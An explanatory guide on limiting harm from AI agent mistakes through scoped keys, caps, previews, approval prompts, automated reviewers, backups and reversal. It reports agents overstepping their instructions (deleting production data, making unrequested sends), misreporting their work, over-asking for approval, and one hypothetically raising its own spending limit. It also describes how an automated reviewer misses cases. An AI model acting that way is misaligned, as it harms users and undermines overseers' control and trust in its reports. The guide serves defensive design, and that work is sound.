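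Target has changed its customer agreement so that a purchase through an AI agent counts as one the customer authorised, according to Black Enterprise. This makes it harder to dispute the charge as unauthorised, but does not by itself remove any right to return the goods. A customer who returns an unopened item in the wrong size may lose only time and postage, but bears the full price of a non-refundable ticket or a perishable order.

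## Limits that apply before the action runs

Kalenda could have avoided nearly all the claims against it by giving its agent a key that worked only on test accounts. The live system would then have rejected the deletion, whatever the agent had misunderstood. An instruction to stay within test accounts would have helped only if the agent followed it.

### Instructions and enforced rules

An instruction in the model's context makes a forbidden call less likely, but nothing checks the call against it. An enforced rule runs in ordinary software outside the model, either in the harness or in the system that receives the call, and that software rejects any call that breaks the rule. The software doesn't take the model's reasoning into account, so it blocks the call even if the model forgets an instruction, misreads it or decides that the case is an exception.

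Clear instructions help keep agents within their limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that passage. However, few users can list every forbidden action in advance. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 286 tasks with no technical barrier to exceeding their instructions. The agents exceeded them in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference.

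*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file and a gate, a simple filter with no AI model in it, placed between three programming agents and a mock service. In 90 runs with the gate, agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary five times, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

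Because of an error in Dhuri's script, no agent was tested on that service with the rules file but without the gate, so his study doesn't measure how much the file would have prevented by itself. Two of the file's rules also conflicted on these tasks. One agent, Codex CLI, followed the rule that contradicted the task, which lowered its score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%.

An enforced rule covers only the calls that pass through it and the conditions someone wrote into it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that share systems, reports that enforced permissions blocked the forbidden actions and prevented most of the harm when the agent could complete its task. But an agent could still disadvantage another by misreporting the state of its work. Ordinary permissions control who may send a status message but do not check whether the message is true.

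### Keys that open less

Railway offers four levels of access, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest:

- An account token opens everything in every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token opens one workspace, which suits a team's automated software releases.
- A project token opens one project, and the user can narrow it to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth, a standard for giving outside apps limited access, grants only the permissions that the user has agreed to.

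The PocketOS token was at the first level. With a narrower key, the host rejects any call outside the key's scope, including a repair nobody asked for. It still accepts a wrong call inside the scope, such as the change to order 4471. A deployer therefore has to check which operations a key allows as well as which systems it gives access to.

If a key expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a month later can't use it. Expiry does little against a mistake in the current session, because a deletion takes seconds. Keys are also easy to expose by accident. Dhuri's own test software left the keys of four AI companies within reach of every agent, and one agent printed all four. Railway's MCP server uses short-lived tokens and keeps them off the user's disk.

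If production has separate credentials and the agent's key works only in staging, the live system rejects any command the agent sends there by mistake. This protection fails if the agent can access a production key or if the two environments share a database. An agent may also reach production indirectly, by releasing code. On Railway, an administrator can hide a restricted environment's settings and logs from other team members, but those members can still release new code to it.

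Read-only access stops an agent from changing or deleting anything in the system it reads, and many reporting tasks need nothing more. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) suggest giving a data-analysis agent read-only access to its source data and a separate folder for its own queries and charts. They published no measurements of how well this works. Read-only access does not prevent disclosure, because an agent that also has an email tool can still copy a customer list into a message.

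A list of permitted recipients limits where money or data can go. It would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift to a stranger, but it doesn't check whether the amount or the contents are right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The auditor is on the list and the agent is allowed to send files, so both checks pass. In this example an attacker planted the instruction, but an agent could easily attach the wrong file by accident. The list also gives no protection if the agent can add names to it.

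### The ceiling on a repeated error

A cap limits the size of one payment or the total paid over a period. It works without anyone judging whether a payment is right, so it also limits the loss from mistakes nobody foresaw.

Suppose a shop's software lets its agent issue refunds of up to €200 each and no more than 30 an hour. A fault then makes the agent refund the wrong customers until someone stops it. The number of refunds can't exceed the hourly limit multiplied by the hours that pass, and none can exceed €200. Therefore:

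*loss ≤ cap per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped*

If staff stop the agent after 4 hours, the maximum loss is €200 × 30 × 4 = €24,000. The loss also can't exceed the balance the agent can access, including any overdraft. If the refund account holds €8,000 and has no overdraft, the shop can lose at most €8,000.

If the payment system also limits total refunds to €5,000 a day, the agent reaches that limit after 25 refunds of €200, which takes 50 minutes, and the system rejects the rest. The loss that day stays at €5,000, well below the €24,000 ceiling, even if nobody notices until the evening. Because the limit resets at midnight, a fault that starts at 10 pm and runs for 4 hours could still cost €10,000, unless the limit applies to any 24-hour period.

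The formula holds only if software enforces each number. If 30 refunds an hour is only the agent's usual pace, a faulty loop could issue thousands. An agent may get around a per-payment cap by splitting a €1,000 bill into five payments, so it also needs an aggregate limit. The market access rule similarly requires brokers to limit both single orders and total exposure. The aggregate limit has to cover every agent and key that draws on the account, since ten agents with €5,000 each can lose €50,000.

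Spending caps miss small errors that recur, such as a needless subscription. They also limit only the direct loss, not the cost of repair and legal advice. Caps can protect data too if they count records rather than calls. A limit of 50 orders per cancellation would have blocked the batch in which the faulty filter cancelled 3,000 paid orders.

### Spending mandates

New standards for payments by agents attach such limits to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses mandates, records that the user signs with a cryptographic key so that others can detect later changes. In that first version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. To let the agent buy something later, the user signs an intent mandate, which describes the purchase and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate payment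 mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent is involved.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in the same month, is simpler. The agent passes the seller a payment token that has a maximum amount and an expiry time and works only for that seller.

Software can check a price, a seller or a date exactly, but checking whether an item fits a description is much harder. An intent mandate for a winter coat under €150 may let the agent buy one in the wrong size for €149. A customer who reads the cart mandate could catch that mistake. Mandates may be just as useful after a mistake, because a signed record shows what the customer authorised. But under many banks' terms, the customer may still have to pay when the agent exceeds that authority.

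### Previews

A preview shows what a change would do before it takes effect. Railway's staged changes, for example, collect edits to a project and list the differences, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. Previews are a good way to catch an error of scale, such as 3,000 cancellations where the user expected 40.

A preview helps only if someone reads it, and Alexey Grigorev approved his agent's plan without reading the list of resources it would destroy. Software can do some of the checking, for instance by rejecting any plan that deletes a database. The system should also apply exactly the change the person saw, and show a new preview if the details have changed since. The agent must also be unable to bypass the preview. Railway already had staged changes, but the PocketOS agent deleted the volume through the API, which did not use them.

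### How well people review requests

An approval step can in principle catch any mistake a person would recognise, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the step is failing. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

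*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of file damage by agents. It links 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that did not show what the command would do to the user's files, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

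Anthropic also measured whether people notice a harmful request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer with a live database may be more careful than the result suggests. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

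In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three permission systems with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the actions the task required. When a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person, the figures were 53.9% and 3.1%.

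That is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but Yan's participants saw plain descriptions and at most 18 prompts. Some of their approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 allowed a call to the airport that nobody had requested, perhaps because it seemed useful. More worryingly, 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

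### Fewer and better confirmations

People make better decisions about an agent's requests when the approval prompt gives them more information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
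|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was small and the statistical range for that difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although half the requests they saw were harmful. In ordinary work harmful requests are much rarer, and people probably pay less attention.

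These times explain why a few confirmations may protect better than many. At 33 seconds each, 100 careful decisions a day take 55 minutes, which few people will keep up, while five take less than three minutes. A deployer can require confirmation only for actions that are irreversible or unusually large, and rely on enforced rules for the rest. Each confirmation should name the target, the amount or number of records, and whether anyone can undo the action. "Delete the production database and all its backups, with no undo" is much harder to approve without thinking than a line of code with an identifier in it.

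Reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own. In Yan's third system, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those who reviewed everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, but they may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the risky cases.

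An agent that runs overnight may have nobody available to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code by default refuses any call that needs approval in such runs unless the deployer has allowed it beforehand. This is safer than letting the call through, but the job may fail.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, is a separate model that checks riskier calls before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier, harder test in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, though the agent could usually find another way to do the job.

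The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The reviewer is much harder for the agent to ignore than an instruction, but it can misread a request just as the agent can. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

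### What strict limits cost

Strict limits also stop useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 programming agents on 89 tasks, with and without the kind of restrictions large companies use. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved network addresses, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

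The study did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevented, so it can't show whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. The agents also learned of the limits only when a command failed. Telling agents about the limits beforehand might reduce the effort wasted on failed commands, so instructions remain useful even where software enforces the rules.

### Agents that stop when something is missing

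Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want agents to pause more often. They argue that common tests encourage guessing, because an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that asks may run out of turns. They propose "informed abstention", in which software checks three things before a call runs:

- Does the call have all the information it needs? "Give Sarah a bonus" leaves out the amount and possibly which Sarah.
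- Can the agent confirm the state it is relying on, such as whether an earlier step worked?
- Has the user explicitly approved this step, if it makes a commitment or a major change?

If a check fails, the software blocks the call and reports what is missing. The agent then asks the user, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person.

Researchers tested the checks on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server management. In 120 of them, the correct response was to stop. With the checks, the models stopped in 87.5% to 90.8% of those cases, compared with 50.8% to 80.0% without them. They completed 75% to 92% of the 24 safe tasks.

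Putting the same policy in the prompt worked less reliably. GPT-4o completed 79.2% of the safe tasks with no policy but only 4.2% when told to be careful, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. These results are preliminary because each of the 24 safe tasks shifts the score by about four points, and because the researchers built the dangerous scenarios around the same three gaps that their checks detect.

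A simpler version of the idea is for the agent to stop whenever it feels unsure, but this works only if the agent recognizes its uncertainty. Lobstar Wilde apparently treated its whole balance as a new purchase without any sign of doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. This is only an association, since the tasks that prompted a question may have been easier to get right.

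Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian partly avoid this problem because software can detect an empty field without relying on the model's reported confidence. But if the model fills the field with a guess, that check passes. A stricter check would verify where the value came from. The shop's order system could not detect that 4471 was wrong, but the harness had both the call and the clerk's message, so it could have refused any order number that did not appear in that message.

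## Limits that apply after the action has run

Some mistaken actions will pass every check, as a well-formed refund to the wrong customer easily could. How much is lost then depends on how quickly people react and whether the systems involved can still reverse the action. Most of the preparation for both has to happen before the mistake.

### The order of response

The same six steps apply to a deleted database and to a wrong payment:

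1. Detect the mistake. The signal should come from outside the agent, for example from an alert on the number of deleted records, because the agent's own report may be false.
2. Stop the agent by ending its process. A message in the chat is only more text for the model, as Summer Yue found. Jobs that the agent has already queued in other systems keep running, so staff have to cancel those separately.
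3. Revoke its credentials, including any it found for itself. A scheduled run or a second copy of the agent could otherwise carry on with the same key.
4. Preserve the logs: the text the model received, each command with its result, and the access logs of the systems it reached. Restarting the agent or rebuilding a server can erase them.
5. Restore what is missing or wrong.
6. Reconcile the restored records with what happened elsewhere in the meantime.

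If staff restore a database while the agent still has a working key, the agent may delete the data again. If they restore it before copying the logs, they may overwrite the evidence of which records changed. If the mistake was a payment, someone should call the bank while a colleague stops the agent, because the time to recover the money is already running out.

Jin and colleagues warn that after an agent fails, nobody may be able to tell which tool call caused the failure. Their Agentao software therefore records structured events and a trace that engineers can replay.

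Reconciling restored data with outside systems is easy to forget because the system already works again. PocketOS's restored database, for instance, had no accounts for some of the firms that Stripe was still billing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the record that justified it. If an agent stored the wrong bank details for a supplier and then paid 14 invoices, staff could use those links to find the payments. Such features are still rare in research. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey's sample offer any way to roll back.

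### Why the same agent should not make the repair

Telling an agent to fix its own mistake can be risky, even if it seems to be the quickest response, because the agent still has the same permissions and its context still contains whatever led to the mistake. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse, whereas a person who notices one stops and asks for help.

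In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents recover from errors. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the exact state just after each error and had up to 12 models continue from there. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. If the task involved a simulated customer, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error.

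Without help, the models completed about 2% of recoveries. Telling them that there had been an error, or exactly where it was, made almost no difference. Giving them a repair plan raised this to 5%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% without help and 27% with a plan.

In the telecoms and banking tasks, two models left the error uncorrected and changed the affected record again in about a quarter of their runs, for example by buying data for the wrong line. The researchers did not judge whether each further change was itself an error. In another set of tasks, 84 runs corrected the error with the help of a plan, but 13 of them later undid the correction. In tasks with personal apps, 40 of 84 runs that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place, and these errors included duplicate payments.

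*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more favourable results, with agents correcting 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks without help. The two studies probably measured different kinds of error. Many of the desktop errors were local and could be corrected as the agent worked, whereas Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had left a lasting change, often after a message reporting success. Of their 129 errors, 15 were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. In the two environments where GPT-6.1-sol ran, it completed 54% of recoveries from fixable errors when it had a plan.

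An agent can therefore reasonably correct a mistake in the middle of a task. If the mistake has made a lasting change to a live system, it is safer for a person to work out the repair first. A new session could then make the repair, using credentials that give access only to the affected records.

### When a retry repeats the damage

A retry can do harm even if the first attempt was correct. Suppose an agent orders a payment, the bank makes it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error, and if it tries again, the bank pays twice.

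*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation in 12 business tasks. In the main test, which used two small models, agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect in 53% of trials.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to each request so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. Sending the labels helped only a little at first, because three of the 12 receiving systems checked them. When the researchers made all 12 check, two commercial models recovered in 97% of the trials of tasks they could complete when there was no fault, and there were no duplicates.

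The label has to stay the same for a given refund, whichever task issues it. In this benchmark, the software computes the label from the task, the tool and the inputs, so if someone reruns a batch of refunds as a new task, every label changes and the bank treats the refunds as new. A label made from the order number and the reason for the refund would still match.

On four tasks where a change stopped halfway, neither retries nor labels led to any recoveries. Checking the state of the system before trying again worked in 26% of trials, but all the successes were on the one task where the agent could both see the half-finished state and complete it.

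### Soft delete

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how Railway's 48-hour soft delete works for a volume that someone deletes in the dashboard:

1. Railway checks that the user has access to the environment and is an administrator. Users who have set up a second login factor must also pass that check.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and leaves the data on the disk.
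3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, Railway clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. If none arrives, it destroys the volume permanently.

The code he published deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for the delay, or leaves out the user or the number of the change. An agent's request may well be incomplete, so it would be safer to apply the delay by default and require a separate permission to skip it. Since the PocketOS accident, Railway has delayed deletions through its API as well, and according to Abdelwahab it now delays the deletion of the backups too.

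A 48-hour recovery window can be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, the volume is gone for good at 6 pm on Sunday, and an email about the deletion may sit unread in an office inbox until Monday. A seven-day window would cover the weekend, but the company would pay for the storage longer, and customers who had asked it to erase their data would have to wait longer.

A soft delete protects only against deletion. If an agent overwrites 10,000 prices with wrong ones, the old prices won't be in the trash to restore.

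### Backups out of the agent's reach

To recover overwritten data, the company needs an older copy. The safest arrangement is for a separate backup account to fetch the data with its own read-only key. The production system then holds no key to the backups, so an agent that searches that system for credentials can't find a way into them. Some storage services can also block deletion of a copy until a set date, even if the owner requests it.

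Restoring a backup can destroy good data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a case in which an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the backup removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

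Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with databases and Git. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted the other person's row. In Git, the usual command for undoing the last change removed a colleague's later work from the project's current version and left the agent's in place. These were small tests designed to check specific claims about undo, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often.

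After an agent makes a mistake in a busy system, staff should usually restore the backup beside the live data and copy back only the records the agent damaged. This takes longer than replacing everything, but it keeps the orders and messages that have arrived since the backup was made.

### How old the data may be, and how long the restore may take

A company can judge its backups only after deciding how much recent work it can accept losing, measured in time, and how long it can manage without the system. Engineers call these limits the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

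Restored data can be older than the interval between backups. If a shop starts a two-hour backup at midnight every night and an agent deletes the database at 1:30 am, that night's copy is incomplete and the newest usable one is more than 25 hours old. In the worst case the shop loses almost 26 hours of orders, so a nightly backup can't guarantee that it loses no more than 24 hours of data.

Backups can undo a mistake only if they are kept for longer than it takes someone to notice it. If the shop keeps backups for seven days and nobody notices for ten days that an agent has corrupted the prices, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices.

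The speed of the equipment sets a minimum time for restoring data. Copying 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes per second takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, not including time to check the result. Staff may need just as long to find the right copy and decide to use it, and they can learn the actual time only by rehearsing.

The limits should depend on how people use the data. Kalenda, the appointment company that took 30 hours to restore its records, might set a limit of four hours for clinics and a day for gyms. Tighter limits cost more because they require more frequent copies and perhaps a standby system.

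### Holding an action before it becomes final

With delayed settlement, the system accepts the agent's order but does not complete it until a set time has passed or the whole task has succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) does this with an outbox that holds an agent's messages and other outside effects until software has checked the whole task.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, measured how much a hold helps. Their system sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. It makes a hotel reservation immediately and cancels it if the task fails, but it keeps a confirmation email back until the task is complete. The researchers made an email task fail in five ways, 100 times each, and counted the emails that went out anyway:

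| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Returning the agent to a saved state and running it again | 200 |
| Holding the email until the task is complete | 0 |
| The same hold, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

The hold still let all 500 correct emails through. Two older methods from database engineering also stopped every wrong email, but they required more programming for each tool. The last row of the table shows that the hold gives no protection if someone has put the action in the wrong class.

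This kind of hold stops a payment when the task fails or someone cancels it. If the task finishes normally but the amount is wrong, the payment goes through unless the deployer has added a check on the amount, which Mohammadi and colleagues leave to the deployer. They point out that if a task releases two held payments and the second fails, the first has already been sent.

### Compensating actions

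A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for a hotel booking. It doesn't restore the previous state. The hotel may keep a fee, and a customer who was charged twice may have paid overdraft interest before the refund arrived.

Several research systems automate undoing an agent's actions. The goal, as defined in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), is that a task takes effect only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for everything done so far. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes rolling back the agent's own state, which means deleting some text, from rolling back its changes to the world. STRATUS, an earlier system summarised in *POLAR* (2026), keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

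*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary software outside the model logs every tool call. When a call fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software runs the matching reversal for each logged call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It starts with the most recent call because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

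In the hardest test of RAC, an agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail, and then cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with recovery instructions in its prompt, while RAC succeeded in two of three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three times, including RAC. Three attempts are too few for firm conclusions, but these results give no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

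RAC also has two weaknesses that matter for single mistakes. It normally starts when a tool reports an error, so a wrong payment that succeeds won't trigger it unless the deployer has written a check for that. If RAC finds no reversal for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. The action may instead be permanent, like sending an email, so RAC can treat some of the most dangerous actions as harmless.

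Automatic reversal can also run out of control. In another test, Perera and colleagues removed the spending limits from SagaLLM, a competing system, and counted about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. They had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might have behaved differently. Still, software that issues refunds to correct an agent's mistakes needs a cap as much as the agent does.

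### What nobody can reverse

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is restoring it has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A message that someone has read fails the third requirement. The sender can delete it from the server or send a correction, but the recipient has still read the price, the diagnosis or the insult. The same is true if a warehouse has shipped the wrong goods and the customer has used them, or if a doctor has treated a patient based on a wrong record.

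An agent could destroy an hour of someone's writing just by closing a browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

They also sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Example | Share of tools |
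|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an account balance | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | 5.8% |
| Compensable | Making a booking with a small cancellation fee | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Locking a colleague out of a system | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Sending an email to a customer | 21.5% |

Of the tools that can change something, 57% fall into the last class, but the ratings are only drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, and he put 67 in a more serious class. The percentage is also based on tools rather than calls, so it does not show how often agents take irreversible actions.

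### A refund that goes wrong in two ways

An invented example shows how these limits work together. Every figure in it is assumed.

A shop owes 500 customers €40 each, a total of €20,000, and asks an agent to send the refunds from an account that holds €400,000. The refund list gives each amount as 4,000 cents. The agent reads the amounts as euros and starts sending each customer €4,000. After 100 payments the account is empty.

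The shop owed those 100 customers €4,000 in all, so the excess is €396,000. If it recovers 60% of that, or €237,600, it loses €158,400. It still owes the other 400 customers €16,000 and has no money in the account to pay them.

A cap of €200 per payment would have blocked this error entirely, because the payment system would have rejected the very first refund.

Now suppose the agent reads the amounts correctly and pays all 500 refunds, but then the batch runs again. Each payment is €40, so the per-payment cap stops none of them, and the duplicate payments total €20,000. A limit of €25,000 a day would leave only €5,000 for the second batch, so the system would stop it after 125 payments.

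The shop could also hold every payment for 24 hours and run a check that catches 90% of duplicates. Of the €5,000 that gets past the daily limit, the shop would then lose €500 on average. But the check may catch every duplicate in nine accidents out of ten and none in the tenth, which gives the same average. If it compares payment numbers and the second batch has new ones, for example, it will miss every duplicate and the shop will lose the full €5,000.

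| Limits in force | Excess if cents become euros | Excess if the batch runs twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | €396,000 | €20,000 |
| €200 cap per payment | €0 | €20,000 |
| €25,000 daily limit | €23,760 | €5,000 |
| Daily limit, plus 24-hour hold with duplicate check | €23,760 | €500 expected |

The daily limit greatly reduces the loss from the first error, since only six payments of €4,000 fit under it. The duplicate check doesn't catch that error because none of the six payments is a duplicate, but someone might notice them during the 24 hours.

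### What the limits cost the shop

These limits also affect refunds when the agent makes no mistake. The hold makes 500 customers wait a day longer for their money. If 25 of them contact the shop, replying at €6 each costs €150 per batch. The daily limit delays correct refunds whenever the shop owes more than €25,000 in one day. The cap requires a person to approve every refund above €200. Ten approvals a week, at five minutes each and €60 an hour, cost €2,600 a year.

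The cap is worth having if the shop expects the cents error more often than about once in 60 years, since €2,600 a year is 1.6% of the €158,400 it would lose. The case for the hold is weaker. It reduces the expected excess from a double run by €4,500, or by €1,800 if the shop would have recovered 60% anyway. With that recovery, the hold is worth its €150 per batch only if at least one batch in 12 runs twice. A shop with that problem should fix its software first. The hold might still be worthwhile for errors nobody has thought of, but the shop can't calculate that benefit.

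Each limit catches only certain errors. If the agent had sent €40 to 500 people who were owed nothing, the payments would have passed the cap, the daily limit and the duplicate check, and the shop would have had to compare them with its list of complaints to find the error. A second limit is useful when it catches errors that the first one misses, so adding a €150 cap to a €200 cap would achieve almost nothing.

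Two limits also help little if the same credential can defeat both. If each limit fails in one accident out of ten and the failures are independent, both fail in one out of a hundred. But if the agent's key can also change the payment settings, the agent may respond to a "limit exceeded" message by raising the daily limit and releasing the held payments. The chance that both fail could then be close to one in ten. The shop should therefore put the cap, the daily limit and the release of held payments under a separate login, and keep that login off any machine where the agent runs.
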